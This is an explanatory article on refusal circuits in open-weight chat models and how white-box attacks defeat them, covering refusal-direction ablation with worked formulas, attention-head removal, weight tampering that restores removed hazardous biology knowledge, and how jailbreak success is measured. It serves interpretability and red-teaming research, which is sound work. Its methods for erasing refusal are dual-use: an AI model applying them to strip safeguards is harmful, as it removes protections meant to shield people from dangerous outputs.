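# Interference between safety circuits in language models under white-box attack

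## What is a safety circuit, and what is a white-box attack?

A safety circuit is the set of connected parts inside a chat model, such as Llama, Qwen or Gemma, that makes the model refuse a request it has recognized as harmful. A white-box attack is an attempt to defeat that refusal by someone who can read the model's weights (the numbers set during training), its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a particular text) and its gradients (which show how the output would change if any of those numbers changed slightly). Most of what researchers know about safety circuits under white-box attack comes from models with roughly 1 to 72 billion weights that anyone can download.

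### Inside a transformer

Nearly all chat models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a project that teaches these ideas to beginners. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to this stream, so at any depth the stream equals the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers contributed. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and layers affect one another only through it. After the last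 layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, known as the MLP. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write a layer as two additions, where xᵢ is the residual stream at position i:

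after attention: x′ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

after the MLP: x″ᵢ = x′ᵢ + MLP(x′ᵢ)

Attention draws on position i and all the positions before it. The MLP works on position i alone.

The attention part consists of many attention heads that run in parallel, and each adds its own result to the residual stream. A head moves information from one position to another, and two separate pieces of its weights control the job. The query-key (QK) circuit settles where the head looks, by comparing the vector at the current position with the vector at each available position and giving each a share of attention. The output-value (OV) circuit settles what the head takes from those positions and writes into the residual stream. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, put both into one line:

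head output at position i = Σ (over j ≤ i) Aᵢⱼ · W_OV · xⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, and W_OV is a matrix that stays the same for every text. An attacker who controls only the text cannot change W_OV, but can change the vectors xⱼ and, through them, the attention shares. The attention shares are the easier half to study because they can be plotted. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026), a paper on more readable transformers, calls the OV half opaque because it carries dense vectors whose individual numbers need not correspond to anything a person could name.

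An MLP neuron, in its simplest form, takes a weighted sum of the residual stream at one position, applies a simple non-linear function, and adds a fixed vector scaled by the result back to the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have written to the same stream. This crowding is one reason to expect components to interfere with one another.

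### From safety training to refusal

Developers first train a model to predict text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower goal. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) lists two of the usual ways to teach a model to refuse. Instruction fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good replies, and reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the kinds of reply that people prefer. Both adjust the existing weights until the model is likely to refuse harmful requests. Because neither adds a separate refusal module, refusal relies on the same heads and neurons that handle grammar and geography, and researchers have to search for the ones involved.

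*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the idea of a circuit with a tiny made-up example that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words and raises the score of "Prize". A safety circuit has the same general structure but many more parts. Some components detect that a request is harmful, and others turn that signal into the opening words of a refusal.

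A safety circuit is whatever connects a model's detection of a topic to its response. Detecting a topic and refusing to discuss it are separate steps, at least for political censorship, one of the two test cases in *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026). Simple classifiers trained on the activations of four models recognised politically sensitive content with 94 to 99 percent accuracy, but the models responded to it very differently. Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda in 94 percent of the reviewed cases, while GLM-4-9B gave accurate answers in 88 percent.

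### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers test whether a component belongs to a circuit by interfering with it and watching the output. Ablation removes the component's contribution, usually by overwriting it with zeros or with its average over many texts. In the Nobel circuit, zeroing the head means the neuron receives "Peace" but not "Nobel", so the model stops predicting "Prize". Ablation is imprecise because an activation may carry several facts at once (that the text is English, that it concerns a landmark, that the landmark is the Colosseum), and all of them are removed together.

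Activation patching is more selective. It replaces a component's activation on one prompt with the same component's activation on another. Lincroft and colleagues give the model the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", which it completes with "Rome". They then run a matching prompt about the Eiffel Tower, copy one activation from a middle layer, and insert it at the same layer in the Colosseum run. The model now answers "Paris". Since the prompts differ only in the landmark, the copied activation must have carried information about the landmark.

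Patching can run in two directions. Copying activations from an altered prompt into a normal run shows which components are necessary for the behaviour, because replacing them breaks it. Copying activations from the normal run into an altered one shows which are enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that both results hold only for the kind of prompts the experimenter used.

Steering adds a vector to the activations, or rescales them, while the model runs. Arditi and colleagues asked Gemma 7B IT for three physical benefits of yoga, and it listed them. When they added a "refusal direction", a vector whose strength raises or lowers the chance of refusal, the model declined to discuss yoga on the grounds that it might be dangerous.

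### What a white-box attacker can reach

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data, while in a black-box attack the attacker knows little or nothing and may only be able to send queries. "Gray-box" attacks fall in between, and NIST's examples include an attacker who has the model but not its training data. Most work on language models ignores this distinction and calls an attack white-box if the attacker can read the weights, activations and gradients. NIST says white-box attacks are worth studying because they test a system against the worst case. NIST's definition of white-box attacks also includes adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

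White-box access still comes in levels. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, group attacks by what the attacker changes:

- **The input text.** The attacker only supplies words, but gradients help to choose them. Adversarial suffixes, strings that an attacker appends to a request, belong here; the best-known method for producing them is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG.
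- **The activations.** The attacker intervenes while the model runs, with the same kinds of operation that researchers use for ablation and steering. The request itself can stay in plain language.
- **The weights.** The attacker trains the model further or edits it directly, and everyone who later uses that copy gets the altered model.

The last two levels are closely related. Arditi and colleagues show that erasing a direction from the activations at every layer is exactly equivalent to a change to the weights, so an attacker can make a temporary intervention permanent.

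An experiment by Che and colleagues on Llama-3-8B-Instruct shows how much the level of attack matters. They trained copies of the model to forget hazardous biology and then tried to bring the knowledge back. The original model scored 70 percent on a multiple-choice test, while the copy with the best balance of forgetting and general ability scored 26 percent, about what guessing would give. The best of five input attacks raised the copy's score to 28 percent, and the best attack on activations or weights raised it to 66. A developer who had tested only inputs would have thought the knowledge was gone. The experiment concerned forgotten facts, not refusals, but in both cases failures found through inputs set only a lower limit on how badly a model can behave.

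Outsiders normally cannot access the activations or weights of a closed model, because they reach it through a company's servers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can access all three levels. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that users can also switch off any external filter that ships with such a model, and that the developer cannot recall copies. When testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to an earlier version. It could not do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Casper and colleagues also count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

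Advanced open-weight models trail the proprietary frontier by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Keeping a model closed protects it only partly, because attackers may be able to use a similar open model to find its weaknesses, a risk raised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Researchers have begun to test tampering more systematically. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, covering both activations and weights.

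### Counting successful attacks

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which the attacked model complies. Measuring it requires deciding how many tries the attacker gets and who or what judges the replies.

The number of tries can greatly change the measured success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version of the measure, in which a request counts as a success if any of up to K replies passes the judge. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. The same attack, with a 1 percent chance of success per try, therefore has a success rate of 1 percent with one try and about 60 percent with 90.

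The simplest judge of whether an attack succeeded is a list of phrases. A reply that contains "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" counts as a refusal, and anything else counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, with 50 harmful requests for each. One translation-based attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96 percent) according to the phrase list. A separate language model, which rated how specific and convincing each reply was, accepted 4 (2.7 percent). The researchers read 50 of the Vicuna replies and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

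White-box experiments can make this error worse. Removing enough attention heads can damage a model until it produces nonsense, which a phrase list scores as harmful compliance because it contains no apology. Milder damage matters too. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which introduces a benchmark for judging such replies, notes that attacks that get past refusal tend to leave the model less capable. Phrase lists can also count a harmful reply as a refusal, since a model may apologise and then help anyway. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) acknowledges this failure in its own phrase-based judge.

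Judging by content is better, but content judges can disagree widely. In the same study by Nguyen and colleagues, one classifier found no successes for an attack where the judging language model counted 56 out of 150. Arditi and colleagues report both a refusal score based on phrases and a safety score from a model trained to detect harmful content. With both scores, a reader can at least see when a model has stopped refusing without doing anything harmful.

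### Opposition, redundancy and dependence

Interference is the umbrella term here for three ways in which safety-relevant components can bear on one another.

Two components are in opposition when they push the output in opposite directions. The residual stream is a running sum, so one component can cancel another by adding the negative of what it wrote. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and neurons do this to free space in the stream. Heimersheim and Nanda mention heads that consistently make a model worse at its task, so that disrupting them improves performance. They warn that a researcher mapping a circuit could find only half of the helpful components, miss all the opposing ones, and still match the full model's performance.

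Redundancy means that one component can perform the function of another that has been removed. In a well-studied case, a model completes sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" using certain attention heads that supply "Mary". If those heads are removed, backup heads that are normally inactive on this task supply the name instead.

Dependence means that a later component works only if an earlier one has fired, though the dependence is often partial. Frank knocked out one mid-layer head in each of three models and measured how much later heads still contributed to refusal. The contribution shrank but did not vanish in five of the six later heads he tested in Qwen3-8B, three of five in Phi-4-mini and two of three in Gemma-2-2B.

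*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes dependence as an AND gate, which needs all its inputs, and redundancy as an OR gate, which needs any one of them. It adds a third type, the ADDER, whose inputs sum. Removing components one at a time exposes an AND gate, since every removal breaks it, but can miss an OR gate completely, since the remaining input keeps it working. A published safety circuit may therefore be missing backup components.

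The remedy is to remove components together as well as singly. Let E be the rise in harmful compliance, in percentage points, after a removal. The interaction between components A and B is then

I(A,B) = E(A and B) − E(A) − E(B)

or, in words, whatever the joint removal does beyond the sum of the separate ones. Some invented cases:

| Case | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | I(A,B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
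| Redundancy | +2 | +3 | +60 | 55 |
| Opposition | +30 | −30 | 0 | 0 |
| Dependence | +40 | +40 | +40 | −40 |

In the redundant case, removing either component alone raises harmful compliance by only 2 or 3 points. Removing both raises it by 60, which is 55 points more than the single removals combined (60 − 2 − 3), because each component compensates for the loss of the other. In the opposing case, A supports refusal and B works against it. Removing A raises harmful compliance by 30 points, removing B lowers it by 30, and removing both changes nothing. The interaction is 0 − 30 − (−30) = 0 because each component has the same effect whether or not the other is present. A test for interaction alone would therefore miss the opposition, which shows up only in the signs of the single removals. In the dependent case, the second removal adds nothing because the first has already broken the chain.

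Real values of I can mislead in two ways. First, compliance cannot rise above 100 percent. If removing either of two unrelated components adds 70 points to a baseline of zero, removing both can add at most 100, so I is −40 or lower even though neither component depends on the other. Second, refusal is a yes-or-no outcome. Two heads may each supply more refusal signal than the model needs, in which case I is large even though neither head changes its behaviour when the other is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend measures that change smoothly, such as the gap between the model's raw scores for two competing next words, over ones that jump at a threshold. Measuring the remaining head's output before and after the removal would show whether it increased to compensate or was already sufficient.

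The number of combinations also makes an exhaustive search difficult. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 attention heads, which make 662,976 pairs, before counting neurons or groups of three. Chen and colleagues avoid this search by patching in both directions and comparing the results. Connections that appear only when patching breaks the behaviour belong to AND gates, those that appear only when patching restores it belong to OR gates, and those that appear in both cases are ADDERs.

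## Is refusal carried by one direction or several?

Every attention head and neuron writes to the same residual stream, so researchers can look for refusal in the stream before they work out which components put it there. In most of the chat models they have tested, removing one direction from the stream stops the model from refusing harmful requests. Removing some other directions also works, and models rely partly on directions other than the best-known one to recognise harm and to decline requests for reasons unrelated to safety.

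### The difference-in-means method

To find a refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. They averaged the residual stream over each set, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1:

d = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

r = d / |d|

Averaging cancels differences between prompts within a set, such as topic, and keeps the differences between the two sets. The calculation gives a different vector for each layer and token position. Arditi and colleagues chose the vector that changed refusal most while changing the model's other behaviour least.

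The strength of r in an activation x is the dot product r·x: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. Removing the direction means subtracting exactly that much of it:

x′ = x − r(r·x)

Suppose the residual stream had two dimensions instead of thousands, with an average of (4, 5) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference d is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r is (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful activation has a strength of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4 along r, and removal turns it into

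(4, 5) − 6.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, −0.12)

The average harmless activation has a strength of 1.4, and removal turns it into

(1, 1) − 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, −0.12)

Both averages land on the same point because r is the direction of the line between them. Individual prompts can still differ in other directions, but a later layer that used only r to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones can no longer do so. Adding d instead moves the average harmless activation from (1, 1) to (4, 5), where the average harmful activation was.

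In 2024, Arditi and colleagues tested both operations on 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing r at every layer and token position sharply reduced refusals, and the models produced unsafe answers. Adding d at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests.

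Removing r worked less reliably in Llama 2 than the headline result suggests. On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, attacks on Llama 2 7B after removal succeeded 79.9 percent of the time without the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation), but only 22.6 percent with it. In Llama 2 70B, the rates were 62.9 percent without it and 4.4 percent with it. The system prompt made little difference in Qwen 7B, where the rates were 74.8 percent without it and 79.2 percent with it. Something in Llama 2 besides r can therefore sustain refusal when the system prompt is present. This gives little protection against a white-box attacker, who can leave the system prompt out.

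A shared direction is a single point of failure. Many heads may write to r (the next section covers which ones), and some may be able to stand in for others. That redundancy does not help if the attacker erases r from the residual stream, because this removes everything the heads wrote to r.

### Many directions that each work alone

Finding one direction that controls refusal does not rule out others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for them with gradients instead of averages. They required that adding more of a refusal direction make refusal steadily more likely, and that removing it make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones.

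The search found directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models that controlled refusal about as well as the difference-in-means direction or better, with fewer side effects. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, Gemma 2 2B scored 55.8 unmodified, 47.8 with the difference-in-means direction removed and 51.4 with the gradient-based one removed. The difference-in-means direction probably picks up some things that have little to do with refusal, since harmful and harmless prompts differ in other ways too.

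Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions in which every direction works. They describe each region as a cone, built from basis vectors b₁ to b_N at right angles to one another:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

With two basis vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane. It contains the direction (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8), which would need a negative λ. Excluding negative λ rules out combinations in which one part strengthens refusal while another weakens it.

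"The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models: Concept Cones and Representational Independence" reports cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in all the models tested. Each cone was tested by sampling 256 directions from it. The least effective samples became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models. Qwen 2.5 14B supported cones with more dimensions than Qwen 2.5 1.5B did, perhaps because its residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, compared with 1,536 for the smaller model.

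A five-dimensional cone does not mean that an attacker has to remove five directions. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found that one direction was enough to switch refusal of harmful requests on and off reliably in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Using up to five directions added little. Different ways of extracting the direction gave different vectors with similar control over refusal, which fits the cone results well.

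An attacker can disable refusal by removing any one of the many directions in the cone. The cone therefore doesn't make refusal redundant, since a redundant mechanism would survive the loss of any single direction.

### Why right angles do not make directions independent

Directions at right angles look as if they should be independent. If r and v are at right angles, then r·v = 0, and removing v leaves the strength of r exactly as it was:

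r·(x − v(v·x)) = r·x − (r·v)(v·x) = r·x

This holds only at the point of removal, because later layers apply non-linear functions to the whole vector. A component in one of those layers can respond to v and write its result along r.

An invented example shows the effect. Let v be (1, 0), let r be (0, 1), and let the activation be (3, 2). A neuron in the next layer subtracts 1 from the strength of v and adds the result to r if it is positive. Normally it adds 2, which raises the strength of r from 2 to 4. If someone removes v first, the neuron adds nothing and r stays at 2. Removing v therefore halves the final strength of r without changing r directly. In the previous section's terms, r depends partly on v.

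Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction in real models at right angles to the difference-in-means direction. When they removed either direction while the model processed 128 harmful instructions, the other weakened in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. It uses the cosine between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, at every layer under study,

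cos(x, λ) is the same whether or not μ has been removed, and

cos(x, μ) is the same whether or not λ has been removed.

Even under this standard, they found several refusal directions that barely affected one another. Removing any one of them raised the attack success rate well above the rate from removing a random vector, though directions found later in the search were weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, they also removed several of these directions together. The success rate rose with each added direction, and with four or more it was higher than when only the difference-in-means direction was removed. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar gain, which suggests that those directions are versions of one signal.

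Wollschläger and colleagues provide the best evidence here that refusal has separate parts, and that an attacker using the independent directions would have to suppress several of them. But an attacker can still start with the difference-in-means direction, which alone accounts for most of the effect. The steady rise in success also looks more like parts that add up (the ADDER of the previous section) than like backups that each suffice. The search may also have missed some of the variety, because it aimed every direction at the same target replies, which the researchers had produced by adding or removing the difference-in-means direction.

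### Recognising harm and refusing

A model could refuse because it has classified the request as harmful, or because something has made it more likely to produce the words of a refusal. The difference-in-means method cannot easily separate these causes, because the model refuses most of the harmful prompts in the data. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated them by studying harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

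Activations at the last token of the user's instruction grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model went on to accept sat near other harmful requests. Activations at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that the chat template adds, grouped by whether the model was about to accept or refuse, so the same request sat near the harmless ones.

One position gives a direction for harmfulness and the other a direction for refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the two directions in Llama 2 is only about 0.1 (an angle of roughly 84 degrees). But adding either direction made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone could not show that the two do different things.

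The reply-inversion test was designed for this purpose. After a request, the researchers asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". The word that goes with refusing, "No", is now the right answer for a harmless request. Zhao and colleagues found that the usual answers changed as follows:

| Request | No steering | Steering along harmfulness | Adding the refusal direction |
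|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, such as making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful, such as making a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer in both rows, as expected if that direction represents the model's assessment of harm. Steering along the refusal direction gave "No" in the cake row, which could mean either that the assessment of harm stayed the same or that the direction pushes towards negative words. The bomb row is more informative because adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No", meaning that making a bomb could not cause harm. If the direction made requests look more harmful, the answer should have stayed "Certainly".

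In a comment on the researchers' summary post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader raised the related problem that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. The researchers agreed and suggested that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words that express refusal in the given context. If so, the name "refusal direction" describes the vector's effect on the output, and the vector does not necessarily represent a decision to decline.

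If a model recognises harm first and refuses second, refusal should depend on the harm signal. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested this in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct by activation patching, swapping progressively larger slices of the activations that carry moral content between requests in 42 matched pairs. Swapping a single harm direction affected refusal nearly as much as swapping any of the larger slices, but the model's moral judgements kept shifting as the slices grew.

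Even in OLMo-3, the harm direction explains only part of refusal, since about three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside moral content. Llama-3.1-8B differed in that its refusal drew on broad moral content. The Qwen2.5-7B sample was too small to support a conclusion.

An attack on the refusal direction can leave the harm signal intact. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3, the refusal rate fell from 25 percent to zero, but the model's moral judgement score hardly changed (0.73 against 0.75). Zhao and colleagues found that the harm signal also largely survived fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful requests. In Qwen2, a detector they built from this signal correctly classified 75 percent of prompts that use persuasion to get past refusal, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to spot harmful content.

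Conversely, if refusal depends on the harm signal, an attacker who suppresses that signal should remove much of the refusal without altering the refusal direction. *HARC* (2026) starts from the same separation between the harm and refusal directions and introduces a training method that ties them together. A later section covers such defences.

### Refusals that are not about safety

Models also decline when they do not know the answer, often in much the same words. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) checked whether the two kinds of refusal share a direction. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched questions. One question in each set has no answer the model could know, for instance because it concerns a nonexistent person. Another asks for something the model should withhold, such as a real person's private details.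 The other two are answerable, harmless counterparts, one for each of these questions.

For each kind of refusal, the researchers subtracted the average activation on the twins from the average on the refused questions. This gave one direction for "I don't know" and one for "I won't". They did this in Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and in a version of each they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. At the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79, which is an angle of roughly 37 to 46 degrees. Two random vectors in a space this large would be close to 90 degrees apart.

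A simple classifier trained on safety refusals also identified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 percent accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58 to 63 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusals consist mostly of what the two kinds share, while knowledge refusals need something more. They propose that the model first determines that it will refuse and then, in its last layers, specifies the grounds. In the final layer of the further-trained Llama, the shared direction favours words such as "sorry" and "regret", and the difference between the two directions separates words like "illegal" and "privacy" from words like "presently".

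If a model uses the same direction to refuse unsafe requests and to admit ignorance, an attack on its safety refusals could also make it worse at admitting ignorance. This is still a prediction, because the behavioural test by Son and colleagues added the directions but did not remove them. Adding them generally increased refusals, strongly in Llama but only slightly in Gemma.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) did test removal, and they covered a wider range of directions. They computed 11 from different kinds of prompt, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, incomplete questions and requests for things a chat model cannot do. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were mostly 0.4 to 0.6. Adding almost any of them made the model refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The directions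 differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, which ranged from moral disapproval to short expressions of confusion.

Removal told the directions apart. The researchers compared each of the 11 with a twelfth, which they computed from a mixture of all the kinds of prompt. The table gives the share of previously refused prompts that the model stopped refusing:

| Model | Best of the 11 separate directions | Mixed direction |
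|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 14.1% | 81.1% |

The mixed direction is still a single vector, so refusals do share a point of failure, but a narrow sample of refusals may not reveal it. The exact percentages may be unreliable, because Joad and colleagues also report that removing their main safety direction made refusals of safety-related requests collapse. That is hard to reconcile with the 1.8 percent that the same direction achieved in Gemma on the shared test. Even so, the gap between the separate directions and the mixed one is large enough in Gemma and Llama to matter.

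Part of the explanation may be that two directions can look quite different and still act on the same features. Joad and colleagues studied the Gemma and Llama models using sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a few reusable features. They found a small core of features that all kinds of refusal share, along with many that belong to one topic or style.

When a model refuses because it was instructed to, the refusal seems mostly independent of the safety direction. Wang and colleagues instructed their two models to refuse every request, and removing the safety direction then had little effect. When they removed up to five directions taken from refusals of harmless requests, Llama-3.1-8B kept refusing and Qwen2.5-3B became incoherent. Refusal that doesn't depend on the safety direction may partly explain why the system prompt protected Llama 2, although Wang and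 colleagues found that an instruction to refuse only harmful requests gave no such protection in the models they tested.

### Models that one direction does not switch off

In some small models, removing a single direction is not enough to stop refusal, even for harmful requests. An informal replication of the 2024 experiment found that removing the best single direction gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct an average compliance score of only 0.25 out of 1. Removing a low-rank subspace, the space spanned by a few directions, worked better. The score was 0.37 with three directions and 0.30 with five. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the scores were 0.26 with one direction, 0.34 with three and 0.37 with five.

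Size alone cannot explain this, because Arditi and colleagues switched off refusal with one direction in Qwen 1.8B and Gemma 2B, among other models. Refusal in the two small Llama models may be spread over several directions, in which case an attacker would have to suppress them together. Or it may lie along a single direction that the averages estimated poorly, so that adding more vectors captured more of it. Removing five directions still left most of the refusal in place.

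## Which heads and neurons produce refusal?

Attention heads and MLP neurons both contribute to refusal. In several models, researchers have traced part of the path from heads that detect the harmful words in a request to later heads and neurons that produce the words of a refusal. Researchers disagree about which components matter most, partly because models differ and the methods used to study them measure different things.

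### Removing heads one at a time

The most direct search removes each head in turn and records how much the model's response to a harmful request changes. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*. Their score for a head h, called Ships, compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without that head:

Ships(h) = KL(probabilities with h ‖ probabilities without h)

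KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. It doesn't show the direction of the change, so a high score can mean that removing the head makes the model comply, makes it refuse more firmly or damages its language. Researchers have to judge the replies to find out which.

A companion algorithm, Sahara, searches for groups of heads. At each step, it adds the head whose removal, along with those already chosen, most changes the model's internal state across a set of harmful requests. This takes much less compute than testing every combination, but it can miss redundant heads, as other one-at-a-time removals do.

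*Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) reports that when Zhou and colleagues removed one safety head from Llama 2, the attack success rate rose from 4 to 64 percent. The head accounts for 0.006 percent of the model's parameters. Single heads had far less effect in the newer models that Frank tested.

### A gate head in the middle layers

Removing a head can show that it matters, but not whether it starts the refusal or only passes it on. Frank used four methods to work out the order, each comparing a sensitive prompt with a control of the same structure. For example, he paired "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" with the same question about the Berlin Wall.

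Output attribution measures how much each head adds directly to the score of refusal words. Leaving out a normalisation step, it is a dot product:

attribution = (head's output) · (average vector of refusal words − vector of the normal answer's first word)

Frank subtracted the control prompt's value from the sensitive prompt's. In Qwen3-8B, heads in the last layers dominated the ranking. Head 17 in layer 17 (L17.H17) ranked 292nd out of 1,152 and contributed less than 1 percent.

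Directional intervention changes only the part of a head's output that lies along a direction separating sensitive prompts from controls. Frank measured how far this moved the model towards the control answer on the sensitive prompt. L22.H7 had the largest effect, closing 8.8 percent of the gap between the two prompts. L17.H17 came sixth, with 1.8 percent.

Activation interchange is activation patching in both directions. Let ℓ be the average negative log-probability per token of the control answer, which is higher when the answer is less likely. The gap between the prompts is G = ℓ(sensitive) − ℓ(control), and each head gets two scores:

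necessity = [ℓ(sensitive) − ℓ(sensitive, with the head's control activation)] / G

sufficiency = [ℓ(control, with the head's sensitive activation) − ℓ(control)] / G

Frank ran this test on the ten heads with the largest directional effects. L17.H17 had the strongest combination, with a necessity of 1.13 percent and a sufficiency of 0.34 percent. These effects are small but very unlikely to be chance, since none of 10,000 random reshuffles of the signs produced a combination as strong. Frank calls L17.H17 a "gate", a head that helps start the refusal process, and uses "amplifiers" for later heads that strengthen the signal. A stronger gate may exist among the heads he did not test this way.

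The fourth method is the knockout test from the first section. Removing L17.H17 reduced the contributions of five of the six later heads to refusal and increased that of the sixth. Removing almost any head causes some weakening. In a smaller check on 20 pairs, removing L17.H17 reduced the later heads' contributions by 10.5 percent on average, compared with 3.9 percent for ten random heads at similar depths.

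A head can matter to refusal while writing little to the output. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signal is above 1.5. One head, the gate, adds 0.1 directly, and two later heads add 2 each if the gate has fired but only 1 each if it hasn't. The total is 0.1 + 2 + 2 = 4.1, and output attribution assigns the gate about 2 percent of it. Knocking out the gate lowers the total to 1 + 1 = 2, a fall of about half. The model still refuses because 2 is above 1.5, but if one of the later heads is knocked out too, the signal falls to 1 and the model complies.

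Attention patterns fit the same order. The gate attends to the sensitive words on sensitive prompts and to punctuation on the controls, while the amplifiers attend mostly to formatting. Frank found a similar arrangement in two other models, although the heads sit in different places:

| Model | Gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened by knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | L17.H17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
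| Phi-4-mini | L13.H7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | L13.H2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The Qwen evidence comes from 120 politically sensitive prompts, of which Qwen3-8B refused only 9 by an automated count. The gate may therefore have as much to do with evasive or slanted answers as with refusals. Part of the gap G also reflects subject matter, because even a model that never refuses is unlikely to answer a question about Tiananmen Square with an answer about the Berlin Wall.

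MLPs are also part of the refusal circuit. They supplied about 23 percent of the direct contribution to refusal words across Frank's varied Qwen prompts, and about 61 percent on prompts that all concerned one topic. When he swapped the output of whole MLP layers, the most important layers had larger effects than the gate.

### Whether the gate changes the reply

A change in internal signals may not change what the model writes, so Frank altered different groups of heads in Phi-4-mini and had people label the replies to harmful requests as refusals or not. The labellers did not know which heads he had altered, and the first two agreed on 194 of 198 replies.

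| Heads altered | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate, L13.H7 | 32 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| An older, mixed group of 26 heads | 14 |

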